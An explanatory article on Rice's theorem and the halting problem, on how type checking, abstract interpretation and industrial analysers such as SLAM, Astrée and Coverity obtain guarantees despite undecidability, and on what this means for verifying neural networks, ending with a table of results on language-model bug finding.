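# Rice's theorem, program analysis, and whether trained neural networks can be verified

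## The halting problem and Rice's theorem, 1936 to 1953

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that for almost any question about what programs compute, no single algorithm gives the right answer about every program. This rules out general verification of programs, but programmers still verify programs every day. Compilers for TypeScript and Rust, two widely used languages, reject many faulty programs before anyone runs them, and Brown University's *Topics in Programming Languages* covers several such tools before it reaches the theorem. Neural networks are also programs, but nobody writes their inner workings line by line, and the people who build them would like some assurance that a network will never do certain things. The question is whether the theorem or the daily practice is the better guide to how much assurance they can get.

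### Terms

A *program* is a finite text of instructions in some fixed language. On a given input it either finishes, usually with an output, or runs forever. A *semantic property* is a property of what the program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. Returning 0 on input 0 is a semantic property, but being under a hundred lines long is not, because a longer program can compute the same thing. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. When the question is about programs, the inputs are programs.

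Checking a program requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Norvell (2014), in *Incomputability*, states the verification problem in terms of a procedure, a precondition (what one may assume about the input) and a postcondition (what must be true when the procedure ends).

Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, define *static analysis* as reasoning about a program's behaviour without running it. *Dynamic analysis*, such as testing, runs the program and observes what it does. An analysis is *sound* if it never reports an unsafe program as safe. A sound analysis may still raise *false alarms*, which are warnings about faults that cannot occur. The lecture slides *Static Analysis* use "complete" only for an analysis that raises none.

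A *neural network* is a program that turns one list of numbers into another by repeatedly multiplying the numbers by stored values called weights, adding up the products, and passing each sum through a fixed function. *Gradient descent* sets the weights, starting from random values. It measures how wrong the outputs are on example data, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all those changes at once, and repeats these steps.

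### Turing's machines and the halting problem

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers*, described an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A number can encode the whole table, so one machine can take the description of another as its input. Turing meant his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he called a machine "circle-free" if it prints infinitely many of them. He supposed that some machine could test whether any description is of a circle-free machine, and used it to build a new machine that goes through the integers in order, tests each one, and copies out one digit from each circle-free machine it finds. Eventually the new machine reaches its own number. To write the next digit it must first compute that same digit, so it gets stuck, but by construction it never gets stuck, and this contradiction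 shows that the tester cannot exist. Turing then used this result to prove that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0.

Textbooks usually credit Turing's 1936 paper with a different result, the undecidability of the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program finishes on a given input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, note that the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. They find the familiar argument in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name in Martin Davis's 1958 book. They still think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result, because questions about printing and halting are easy to translate into each other. For example, if a program is altered to print a special symbol just before it stops, the new program prints that symbol exactly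 when the original halts.

The modern proof is short. Suppose someone has written a program `halts(p, x)` that always finishes and correctly reports whether program `p` halts on input `x`. Then anyone can write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) is "yes": loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

Suppose we run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops. Either way, `halts` is wrong. The argument does not depend on how `halts` works, so faster hardware or a cleverer method cannot make `halts` correct.

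Strachey (1965) fitted a version of this into a three-line program in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. He wrote that Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953 and that he had promptly forgotten it. Strachey concluded that the function which assigns True to every terminating program and False to every other "cannot exist". A reader named H. G. ApSimon objected, and egdaylight, who writes on the history of computing, agrees with ApSimon. Every program either terminates or does not, so the function exists by definition, but no program can compute it. Each individual program therefore has a definite right answer, and undecidability means that no single method can give the right answer for every program.

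### A perfect checker for a forbidden act

Few people care about halting for its own sake. They want to know whether a program will do something harmful, such as delete all the files on a disk. But that question contains the halting problem. Take any machine M and any input x, and write the following program around them:

```
suspect():
    simulate M on x, inside a sealed interpreter
    delete all files
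```

The interpreter simulates M in isolation, so M cannot affect the real disk. Only the last line can delete anything, and the program reaches that line if and only if M halts on x.

Suppose a perfect checker could take any program and always report correctly whether it will ever delete all files. To find out whether M halts on x, we could mechanically fill in M and x in `suspect` and give the resulting text to the checker, without running `suspect` itself. If the checker reports a deletion, M halts on x; otherwise it does not. The checker would thus decide the halting problem, which no program can do, so no perfect checker exists.

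The argument works for any act, not just deletion, as long as the interpreter can keep M from performing it. The University of Strathclyde's *The Undecidability of the Halting Problem* lists "Will this program ever output 1?" among the questions that no program can answer in general. Fred Cohen's proof from the 1980s that no program detects every computer virus is closely related.

### Rice's theorem

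Rice's theorem extends the result from single behaviors, such as halting, to semantic properties in general. The course notes *Rice's theorem* state it for functions. Let F be any set of computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all computable functions. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes belongs to F. The condition on F excludes only the trivial properties, which either every program has or no program has, so a checker can give the same answer every time.

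For the proof, let P be a non-trivial semantic property and suppose that some algorithm decides it. Consider a program that loops forever on every input, and assume for now that it lacks P. Since P is non-trivial, some other program `g` has it. Given any machine M and input x, write:

```
combined(y):
    simulate M on x, ignoring its output
    return g(y)
```

If M halts on x, `combined` gets past its first line and then behaves as `g` does on every input y. It computes the same function as `g`, so it has P. If M does not halt on x, `combined` never returns anything. It computes the same function as the program that always loops, so it lacks P. The supposed algorithm, applied to the text of `combined`, would therefore determine whether M halts on x, which no algorithm can do for every M and x.

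In the remaining case, where the always-looping program has P, the same argument applies to the opposite property, "lacks P", because anyone who can decide a property can decide its opposite by swapping the answers.

Rice's original paper, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953), takes a different route. It deals with sets of numbers that a program can list, and proves as a corollary that no non-trivial class of such sets is "completely recursive", Rice's term for decidable. Rice explained that this means there is no effective general method for obtaining any information about a set from a program that lists it. He added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

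### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's added sentence turns on the words "for every program". Fix one program and one question, and an algorithm that gives the right answer certainly exists. It is either the one-line program that prints "yes" or the one-line program that prints "no". The difficulty lies in knowing which, and the theorem does not prevent anyone from finding out by a proof made for that program. Turing had seen this in 1936. Though no general process identifies the circle-free machines, he wrote in a footnote, one can often show that certain classes of machines are circle-free. (Arguments since 2016 that use the theorem against AI safety stand or fall largely on this point.)

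The theorem also does not guarantee that a proof for a given program will be easy to find. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that prints a digit each time it finds a new pair of twin primes, primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Whether it prints forever is an open problem in number theory. The program is a few lines long, and nobody designed it to defeat a checker.

The theorem also permits a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". Course notes from the University of Oregon describe this as a choice of two out of three, because an analysis cannot be automatic, always terminate and be exact all at once. A checker that always returns "don't know" is never wrong, but it is useless. The engineering work is in making that answer rare on the programs people actually write.

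The halting proof also applies to a checker that can decline to answer. Suppose `halts` may return "yes", "no" or "don't know", and every "yes" and "no" is correct. The program `contrary` still loops on "yes" and stops otherwise. Applied to `contrary` and its own text, `halts` cannot return "yes", because `contrary` would then loop, and it cannot return "no", because `contrary` would then stop. So it returns "don't know", and `contrary` stops. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that `contrary` stops and can add that case to the checker by hand. The amended checker has a new `contrary` of its own, so every checker can be improved in this way and none is the best. Each `contrary` is a peculiar program, since someone has to build it from the text of the checker itself, but the twin-prime program shows that not all hard cases arise this way.

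Another way to avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem is to restrict the language. According to Brown University, the theorem holds only for Turing-complete languages, which can express every algorithm. The configuration language Dhall rejects functions that call themselves, so nobody can write an endless loop in it. Similarly, a database system can swap two filter conditions in a simple SQL query without changing the result. In Python, the same swap can change what the program does, because even an equality test may run arbitrary code.

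But Rice's result also extends to some languages that are not Turing-complete. He showed that it holds even if we allow only functions that always return a value, or only the *primitive recursive* functions, which are roughly those computable with loops whose number of rounds is known before they start. For example, let a program take a number n, simulate M on x for n steps, and return 1 if M has halted by then and 0 otherwise. This program always finishes, but deciding whether it returns 1 for some n means deciding whether M halts on x, which is the halting problem. A restricted language can therefore guarantee that every program finishes, yet some questions about how its programs behave over infinitely many inputs remain undecidable.

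Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text. A checker can count a machine's states or a program's lines by reading them. Such checks can sometimes establish how a program behaves. If a language has only one instruction for deleting files, and no way to create new instructions while running, then a program whose text lacks that instruction will never delete a file. A checker that passes those programs and flags all others is sound and fast, but it raises false alarms. For example, it flags `suspect` even when M never halts and the last line is unreachable.

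It is possible to decide what a program does within a fixed number of steps. For one input, this only requires running the program for that many steps. The question is also decidable for all inputs together, because a Turing machine can read at most k squares of its tape in k steps, which leaves finitely many cases to try. Without a limit on steps, running a program will eventually show that it does something forbidden, if it does, but a program that is still running and has not yet done so may do it later.

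### Finite memory

All these proofs assume an unlimited tape, which no physical computer has. A machine with n bits of memory, including its registers and program counter, can be in at most 2^n different states. If it receives no input while it runs, each state determines the next. If it has not halted after 2^n steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will repeat the same sequence of states forever. Halting is therefore decidable for such a machine, and so is every other question about what it will do. Outside input complicates the search because a state can then have several successors, but their number is still finite.

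Hamkins and Nenu similarly observe that a repeating loop is the easy kind of non-halting, since one can recognise it when it occurs. No method can recognise in general a computation that runs forever without repeating itself, which requires unlimited memory. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College include the problem of deciding whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 squares of its tape on a given input. This is decidable by the same reasoning, because a machine that is left to run must eventually halt, go past the 500 squares or repeat a configuration.

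The method works for very small n. *To finish on termination* (2012), from the makers of Frama-C, a toolkit for analysing C programs, gives a loop that looks for an 8-bit number whose square is 17, adding 1 each time it fails. With default settings, the toolkit's value analysis cannot decide whether the loop ends. But an 8-bit number has only 2^8 = 256 possible values, and trying them all shows that none has the square 17, so the counter wraps round to zero and the loop never ends.

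A machine with 100 bits of memory has about 1.3 × 10^30 possible states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so its number of possible states has about 41 billion digits. No known general method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

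A trained network on real hardware is also a finite object. One that classifies greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, has 2^6272 possible inputs, or about 10^1888. Its designers know in advance how many steps it takes on each input, so whether any image produces a forbidden output is decidable. There are far too many images to check one at a time, so a usable checker has to cover vast numbers of them in a single step.

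## Type checking and abstract interpretation from the 1970s

Two techniques became the standard ways to get guarantees about programs despite Rice's theorem. Type checking restricts what programmers may write. A compiler rejects every program that breaks certain rules, and programs that follow the rules cannot produce certain errors. Abstract interpretation, which dates from the 1970s, analyzes programs without restricting how they are written. It runs them on sets of values, such as intervals, so that one run covers all real runs. The computed sets include every value that can occur, and often some that cannot. Both techniques are sound, but they also reject or flag some harmless programs.

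### Types as a restriction

A *type* is a kind of value, such as integer, truth value or list of integers. A type error is an operation on a value of the wrong kind, such as adding 1 to "true". No algorithm can decide in general whether a program will ever make a type error. The proof is the same as for deleting files, except that the program adds 1 to "true" after simulating M on x. A type checker therefore tests whether the program's text follows a set of rules, which is easier to decide.

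Older languages such as ALGOL 68 already had rules of this kind, but those rules did not let one procedure work on many kinds of data. Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, set out more flexible rules for ML, a programming language that began as part of a theorem prover at Edinburgh. He proved that a program which follows them never commits a type error when it runs. Programmers mostly do not have to state any types, because the compiler infers them. Take a function that applies `f` to every element of a list `m`:

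```
map(f, m) =
    if m is empty: return the empty list
    otherwise: put f(first(m)) in front of map(f, rest(m))
```

The function takes the first element of `m`, so `m` must be a list whose elements have some type A. It applies `f` to that element, so `f` must turn an A into a value of some type B. The results go into the output, so `map` returns a list of Bs. Milner's algorithm solves equations like these for every part of a program and rejects the program if they have no solution. A and B can be any types, so the same `map` works for lists of numbers and lists of words.

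The rules also exclude programs that would run correctly. ML rejects this expression, although it always returns 5:

```
if 2 + 2 = 4 then 5 else "five"
```

Both branches of a conditional must have the same type, whatever the test. To allow an exception, the type checker would have to determine the test's result, and the test can contain any computation.

Few programmers would need that expression, but Milner gives a more useful one that ML also rejects. A function F takes a function `f` and two values `a` and `b`, and returns the pair of `f(a)` and `f(b)`. If `f` reverses lists, `a` is a list of numbers and `b` is a list of words, this use of F is safe, because reversing works on any list. ML rejects it because a function's parameter must have a single type throughout the function's body. Because of the same rule, ML accepts one of two expressions that compute the same thing and rejects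 the other. The accepted one defines I as the function that returns its input, then applies I to itself. The rejected one passes that function in as a parameter named I and applies the parameter to itself. Being well typed is therefore a property of the text and not a semantic property, which is why an algorithm can decide it.

Programmers accept these losses because type checking helps them find errors and makes compiled programs faster. Milner reported that after nearly two years of use, the ML checker had proved "a valuable filter" that caught a significant proportion of programming errors. Compiled programs are faster because they don't have to carry type labels and check them.

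The losses also seem to be small. At a referee's suggestion, Milner tried the checker on a textbook chapter of general functions for processing data structures. All the functions he examined passed, once he had written out some conversions that the textbook left implicit. This was a small test on code in the style ML was designed for, and Milner admitted that he did not know how much of a burden it was to do without the programs his system rejects. But a programmer whose code fails can usually rewrite it. In the list example, the programmer can write out the pair directly instead of going through F.

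### Exponential in theory, fast in practice

Milner's algorithm always finishes, so whether an ML program has a type is decidable. Researchers also believed for years that the algorithm was efficient on all programs. A 1988 paper by John Mitchell and Robert Harper listed linear running time among the known results. Mitchell later apologised for the error in a note, *complexity of ML typing*, writing, "We now know that it is not even polynomial."

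Mairson (1990), in *Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time*, gives a program that shows the problem. In present-day notation it reads:

```
let x1 = fun y -> (y, y) in
let x2 = fun y -> x1 (x1 y) in
let x3 = fun y -> x2 (x2 y) in
let x4 = fun y -> x3 (x3 y) in
let x5 = fun y -> x4 (x4 y) in
x5 (fun z -> z)
```

The function `x1` turns a value into a pair of copies. `x2` applies `x1` twice and makes 4 copies, `x3` makes 16, and each further line squares the number. `x5` makes 65,536, and the type of the last expression, written out in full, has to describe each one. When Mairson ran this on a workstation, the type checker used over two minutes of processor time and 60 megabytes of memory, and it had printed 173 pages of the type when he stopped it. One more line would raise the number of copies to about 4.3 billion. A compiler can save space by storing repeated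 parts of a type only once, but the size still grows exponentially with the number of lines.

Mairson proved that merely deciding whether an ML program has a type, without writing the type out, takes exponential time in the worst case. His proof turns any machine that runs for exponential time, together with its input, into a short ML program that has a type if and only if the machine accepts the input. The program can be short because the repeated doubling in the example above lets a few lines apply the machine's step function an exponential number of times. The types carry the machine's data. Mairson's version of "true" forces its two arguments to have the same type, which his "false" does not do. The program ends by computing whether the machine rejected and applying the resulting "true" or "false" to two arguments whose types can never match, so a rejection causes a type error.

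Kfoury, Tiuryn and Urzyczyn announced the same result with a different proof in *ML Type-Checking is DEXP-complete* (1989). Some problems solvable in exponential time provably need that long, so no algorithm can make ML type inference fast on every program.

Yet compilers for ML and its descendants routinely infer types without trouble. In *The Essence of ML Type Inference*, Pottier and Rémy attribute this to the small types and shallow nesting of definitions in the programs people write. If type size and nesting depth stay below a fixed bound, inference takes close to linear time. McAllester (1996) had announced a similar result in *Hindley-Milner type inference in pseudo-linear time*, where the time for a program of length n is proportional to n times a factor that stays below 5 for any program anyone could store. Programmers help keep types small by naming their data structures, since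 a name like "list of integers" is short however complicated the structure behind it. Pottier and Rémy add that some real programs do have large types, which are harder for compilers to handle.

ML type inference is the clearest example in this subject of a worst case that does not arise in practice. Most program checkers get round Rice's theorem by changing the question, for example by allowing "don't know" as an answer. ML compilers solve exactly the problem that Mairson proved to be exponentially hard, and they are still fast. Part of the reason may be that programmers avoid the hard cases, since anyone who wrote a function whose type filled several pages would probably notice the delay, or fail to understand the type, and rewrite the function. The speed therefore depends on the kind of programs that people write and have to read, and a six-line program written to defeat the type checker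 can still do so.

### An interval analysis by hand

Types are too coarse to catch many errors. The type "integer" rules out adding 1 to "true", but it cannot show that an index stays inside an array of 10 elements, since 7 and 7,000 are both integers. A checker for array bounds needs to track smaller sets of values.

In 1973 Radhia Cousot attended a summer school where Edsger Dijkstra proved programs correct by devising *invariants*, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop. According to Patrick Cousot's *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (2024), she had the idea of having a computer calculate the invariants, starting with intervals. The two of them developed the idea into a general theory, and their 1977 paper on it became the standard reference.

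Consider a program that fills an array `a`, whose ten elements have the indices 0 to 9:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
    a[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The analysis keeps an interval for `i` at each point in the program. At the test, `i` has either its starting value of 0 or its value from the end of the loop body, so the interval there must cover both cases. Inside the body, the test has succeeded, so the analysis removes values above 9. After the last line, it adds 1 to both ends of the interval.

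In the first round the interval at the test is [0, 0], and the value that comes back is [1, 1]. The smallest interval that covers both is [0, 1]. The next rounds give [0, 2], [0, 3], and so on up to [0, 10], after which nothing changes. This is fine for a loop that counts to 10, but if the limit were a billion, the analysis would need a billion rounds, and with no limit it would never stop.

The Cousots' solution was *widening*. When a bound changes from one round to the next, the analysis sets it to infinity. Here the upper bound moved from 0 to 1, so the interval at the test becomes [0, ∞). A bound at infinity cannot move further, so there can be only finitely many such jumps in a program with finitely many variables, and the analysis always ends.

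The widened interval is correct but loose, and the analysis can tighten it by going through the loop again. Values in [0, ∞) that pass the test lie in [0, 9], and adding 1 gives [1, 10]. Including the starting value 0 makes this [0, 10], so the analysis replaces the infinite bound with 10. This step is called *narrowing*. In some programs the tightening could go on for a very long time, so the narrowing rule has to stop it early.

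| Stage | `i` at the test | `i` in the body | `i` after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
| After widening | [0, ∞) | [0, 9] | [1, 10] |
| After narrowing | [0, 10] | [0, 9] | [1, 10] |

In the loop body, `i` always lies in [0, 9], so every write falls inside the array. This is a proof because the final interval at the loop test contains the starting value of `i`, and one pass through the loop takes any value in that interval to another value in it. `i` can therefore never leave the interval.

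In this program, widening alone proves the writes safe, because the test cuts the interval down to [0, 9]. Narrowing matters after the loop, which ends only when `i` is at least 10. At that point, the analysis puts `i` in [10, ∞) before narrowing and in [10, 10] after it. If the next line used `i` to index an array of 11 elements, the analysis would raise a false alarm without the tighter interval.

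### Where false alarms come from

Suppose `x` lies in [-1, 1] and a program computes `x - x`. The result is always 0, but interval analysis gives [-2, 2]. Its lower bound is the smallest possible first number minus the largest possible second number, or -1 - 1, and its upper bound is the largest first number minus the smallest second number, or 1 - (-1). The analysis keeps a separate interval for each quantity and drops every relation between them, so it treats the two occurrences of `x` as if they could differ. If the program uses the result as an array index, the analysis warns about a negative index that can never occur. Verifiers that push intervals through neural networks have the same problem.

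One remedy is to use sets that record relations between variables. The lecture notes *Abstract Interpretation* (2021) show how an analysis that records linear inequalities, such as "j is at most i - 1", can check the array accesses in a sorting program. Intervals cannot do this if the length of the array is unknown, because whether an access is safe depends on how the index compares with the length. But a simple analysis based on linear inequalities can miss that `x * x` is never negative, since a product of two variables is not linear.

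No choice of sets removes all false alarms, because a sound analyser that always finished and never raised one would decide a non-trivial semantic property. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, in *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, say that only straightforward abstractions avoid false alarms on all programs and inputs. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that a program has a fault. As Ascari, Bruni and Gori (2023) explain in *Logics for Extensional, Locally Complete Analysis via Domain Refinements*, an analysis that overestimates what a program can do may prove it correct but cannot prove it incorrect.

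### Same behaviour, different verdict

The verdict of an analysis can also change when someone rewrites a program without changing what it does. Replacing `y = 0` with `y = x - x` is an artificial example, but ordinary rewriting can have the same effect. Here are two ways to compute the absolute value of an integer `x` in [-1, 1]:

```
if x < 0: y = -x        # version A
else:     y = x

y = max(x, -x)          # version B
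```

For version A, the analysis handles the branches separately. In the upper branch `x` must be -1, so `y` is 1. In the lower branch `x` lies in [0, 1], and so does `y`. The combined result, [0, 1], is exact. For version B, `x` and `-x` both lie in [-1, 1], and the larger of two numbers from that interval could be anything in it, so the analysis gives `y` the interval [-1, 1]. A programmer might well prefer version B because it is shorter, but if `y` is an array index, version B causes a false alarm and version A passes.

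The tightest interval for `y` is the same in both versions because it depends only on what the program computes. But the analysis works through the program text piece by piece and rounds each intermediate result up to an interval, so how much precision it loses depends on how the programmer divided up the computation.

Rice's theorem shows that no analyser can avoid this completely. Take any analyser that always finishes, passes some programs and flags others. If it gave the same verdict to all programs that compute the same thing, passing it would be a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, and running the analyser would decide that property. By the theorem, no algorithm can do this, so the analyser must pass one program and flag another that behaves identically. If the analyser is sound and a crash counts as part of a program's behaviour, both programs are safe and the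 alarm on the second is false. ML's different treatment of the two self-applications of I is an example.

This argument shows only that at least one such pair exists. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract Extensionality*, prove something stronger. For any non-trivial abstraction, the programs on which the analysis loses precision form a Turing-complete class, which means that they suffice to compute everything that any program can compute. For intervals it is easy to see how. Add this line to any program in which `x` lies in [-1, 1]:

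```
if x - x = 1: a[-1] = 0
```

The write never happens, but the analysis cannot exclude it, because 1 lies in [-2, 2]. A designer can add a rule that `x - x` is 0, but then a different expression will cause the same loss of precision. Bruni and colleagues connect their result with code obfuscation, which causes this loss deliberately.

More recent work tries to make the results depend less on how a program is written. Ascari and colleagues give proof rules that can switch to finer sets, and show that these rules can prove every valid statement of the kind they consider, however the program is written. But someone still has to find the proof, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can do that for every program. *The Best of Abstract Interpretations* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2025) gives a logic for proving that the analysis of a given program has already produced the best result its kind of set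 allows. An engineer with such a proof knows that a better result needs different sets and that rewriting the program will not help.

### Is code that is hard to check faulty anyway?

Some practitioners say that none of this matters much. iabervon (2006), in *Limitations and Evolution*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, argued that if it takes substantial analysis to show that a program has no problem, "that's a bug anyway", because the next person to edit the code will probably break it. On this view, good code should be obviously correct, and a checker may stop after a limited effort and report whatever it could not prove. A type checker already works this way, rejecting code it cannot show to be safe, and the programmer then writes something plainer.

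This is good advice for a team that maintains its own code, but it overlooks that people often find easy what a checker finds hard. Any reader can see that `x - x` is 0 and that an absolute value is never negative. A commenter named nix replied that, in his experience, checkers give up even on code that is not particularly contrived. iabervon blamed this mostly on checkers that do not support all the kinds of rule programmers rely on. He added that the original programmer thought of the rule first and then wrote the code to obey it. Other people can read the rule in a comment and confirm it quickly, while a checker has to find it among a vast number of candidates. He proposed letting programmers state such rules in a form the checker can read. He conceded that a strict checker is useful only if it seldom fails on code that people can tell is fine.

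Sometimes the difficulty lies in the task itself. Any program for the twin-prime task raises the question of whether it prints forever, so calling this one badly written would not help anyone find the answer.

iabervon himself named two situations in which his argument does not apply. A compiler has to translate whatever it receives, however strange, so it cannot demand a tidier program before optimising. And someone who runs code submitted by others may want to accept everything that breaks no rule. A strict checker would turn away a lot of honest code there, and the authors may be unable or unwilling to rewrite it.

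The argument is even weaker for neural networks, because no programmer had a rule in mind. Gradient descent sets the weights, so nobody chooses them to fit a reason why the network will behave correctly. If a checker fails on such a network, the network's developers can retrain it, perhaps in a way that makes checking easier, but they have no comments to consult or lines of code to clarify.

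## Static analysis in industry since 2000

Around 2000, companies began running program analysis on real products, some millions of lines long. Microsoft and Airbus wanted proofs about narrow families of programs. Coverity, founded by Stanford researchers, sold a tool that looked for faults in almost any C code but was not guaranteed to find them all.

### SLAM and Windows drivers

A device driver is a program that an operating system uses to control hardware, such as a network card. Many Windows drivers run inside the core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole computer. Around 2000, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani at Microsoft Research started SLAM, a project to check drivers against the rules for calling Windows functions. One rule is that a driver must not acquire a lock it already holds or release one it doesn't hold. Locks keep two parts of a program from changing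 the same data at once.

Ball and Rajamani explained their method with a loop much like this:

```
repeat:
    acquire lock
    old = count
    if there is a request:
        release lock
        count = count + 1
until count = old
release lock
```

SLAM first drops all data except the state of the lock, so every test in the simplified program can go either way. The simplified driver can therefore acquire the lock, skip the `if`, repeat the loop and acquire the lock again. SLAM then checks whether the original program can follow this path. It can't, because skipping the `if` leaves `count` equal to `old`, which ends the loop. SLAM adds whether `count` equals `old` to the simplified program and checks it again. Now the loop repeats only after the driver has released the lock and ends only while the driver holds it, so every path obeys the rule.

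Each round may require another fact, and for some programs the rounds would never end, as one would expect from Rice's theorem, so the tool runs out of time or memory. Microsoft shipped SLAM as part of Static Driver Verifier, a tool for driver developers. In 2010 its researchers reported that a new version had cut false alarms from 25.7% to under 4% for an older class of drivers, and to under 0.05% for drivers built on a newer framework. Ball, Rajamani and their colleague Vladimir Levin also counted 270 real faults in 140 drivers during the development of Windows 7.

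Drivers suit this method because they are fairly short and the rules mostly concern the order of calls. SLAM assumed that the driver used memory correctly, so a driver could pass every rule and still corrupt memory. It also relied on a hand-written model of how Windows calls a driver.

### Astrée and flight control

Patrick Cousot's group in Paris built Astrée, an analyser that applies abstract interpretation to C programs that control aircraft. It looks for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and array indices out of bounds. In November 2003 it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had no such errors. The program had 132,000 lines, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC.

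The group had started with an analyser that raised 1,200 false alarms on this kind of program. They traced the alarms to their causes and added new kinds of sets until, by the time of their 2003 paper, 11 were left. Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, needed one of these additions. A filter might compute each output from the previous two, `x` and `y`, like this:

```
new = 1.5*x - 0.7*y + input
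```

Suppose the input lies in [-1, 1]. If `x` and `y` lie between -M and M, interval analysis allows the new output to reach 1.5M + 0.7M + 1, which is more than M. No finite interval is therefore sure to contain the output after another pass through the loop, so widening sends the bounds to infinity and the analysis warns of an overflow. But the actual outputs stay bounded. The analyser can prove this by tracking the quantity x² − 1.5xy + 0.7y². With no input, one pass multiplies this quantity by exactly 0.7, whatever `x` and `y` are. The input adds only a limited amount, so the quantity stays below some fixed bound, and so does the output. The pairs (x, y) that satisfy such a bound form an ellipse.

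This result is a proof that covered a whole industrial program and left no false alarms. It depended on features of the flight-control code, which used no recursion or run-time memory allocation and repeated the same few patterns many times, so each new kind of set removed many alarms at once. The proof also relied on stated ranges for some of the inputs, and it didn't cover whether the software flies the aircraft correctly.

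### Coverity

*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) describes what happened when Coverity turned a research tool into a product in 2002. Its customers had all kinds of code and did not want to annotate it. The tool checked some of the same rules as SLAM. For example, it followed paths through the source code and reported those that acquired a lock twice or did not release it. But it did not try to cover every possible run. The developers ignored constructs that caused many false alarms or made the analysis too complicated, and sometimes even skipped whole functions or files. By December 2009, about 700 customers had licensed the tool, with more than a billion lines of code among them.

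Bessey and colleagues claim as an empirical law that a reasonable tool will always find bugs in a large system that nobody has checked before. For example, the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix computers, contained the test `geteuid == 0` where the programmer had meant `geteuid() == 0`. Without the parentheses, the program compares the function's address with 0 instead of calling the function. This mistake let any local user take full control of the machine. It was found by a checker that an engineer had written as a quick exercise to get to know the system.

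False alarms mattered more to the business than missed bugs. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, users began to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false, and the company aimed for less than 20% on its established checks. Users also dismissed true reports they didn't understand. One programmer insisted that the C standard allows writing one element past the end of an array. Concurrency errors arise when parts of a program run at the same time. For many years the company gave up on checking for them because they were too hard to explain to many users, although finding them was not too hard.

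A lot of code also went unchecked because tools could not parse it or had faults of their own. Compilers accept many things that the C standard forbids, such as `typedef char int;`, and a tool that follows the standard rejects the file. If the offending line is in a header that every other file includes, the tool checks nothing. A fault in the developers' early research tool made it skip most uses of arrays for more than nine months without their noticing.

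### Soundiness

Coverity was open about being unsound, but many tools with a better reputation also skip some program behavior. In 2015 Benjamin Livshits and co-authors wrote in a short manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*, that every realistic whole-program analysis they knew of deliberately ignored some language features. In Java, for example, a program can build a function's name as text while it runs, then call the function with that name. A sound analysis that can't predict the text has to assume that the program may call almost anything, which makes its results useless. Designers therefore leave such calls out or handle only the easy ones. JavaScript's `eval`, which runs text as code, causes similar trouble.

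Livshits and his co-authors called an analysis "soundy" if it handles most of a language soundly but deliberately ignores a few known features. They accepted this as a reasonable compromise but wanted designers to state which features their analyses ignore. Otherwise, a reader may mistake a soundy tool's clean report for a proof.

Verification works in industry in more than one sense. The Astrée result rules out certain errors in one program, provided its assumptions hold. Coverity has found many real faults in ordinary code, but nobody knows how many it missed. Later industrial tools, such as Facebook's Infer and Zoncolan, were also designed mainly to find faults that programmers would fix.

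### Android and memory-safe languages

Google made memory errors a much smaller share of Android's security vulnerabilities by restricting what programmers may write. A C or C++ program can read or write memory it should not access, such as memory it has already released. Languages such as Kotlin and Rust prevent this, Rust mainly through rules its compiler enforces. Google increasingly wrote new Android code in these languages and left most of the old code in place. Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and under 20% in 2025.

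The old code probably improved too, since people keep finding and fixing its faults, and Google used other defences over the same years. The number of faults per line is a more direct comparison. In November 2025 Google reported about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++. In about 5 million lines of Rust, it had found one vulnerability that came close to reaching users. People have had longer to search the C and C++ code, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Programmers can still switch off some of Rust's checks inside blocks marked `unsafe`, and the compiler doesn't stop them from writing a program that accesses memory safely but does the wrong thing.

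### Faults found by AI systems

More recently, companies have used large language models, neural networks trained on text and code, to look for bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using its Claude models to find *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks one of its own implicit rules, often without crashing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), the test used 21 known bugs from four open-source projects. The model received the unrepaired code and succeeded if it produced an input on which the repaired and unrepaired versions gave different results. In half the trials, the researchers also told it which rule the code should obey.

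In two of the methods, the model read the code and either reviewed it or tried to argue in prose that it was correct. The other two added traditional tools. *Fuzzing* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. *Symbolic execution* runs it on symbols in place of numbers and calculates which inputs would reach a given line.

| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
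|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a language model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with a language model | 0 | 13 (engine confirmed 2) |

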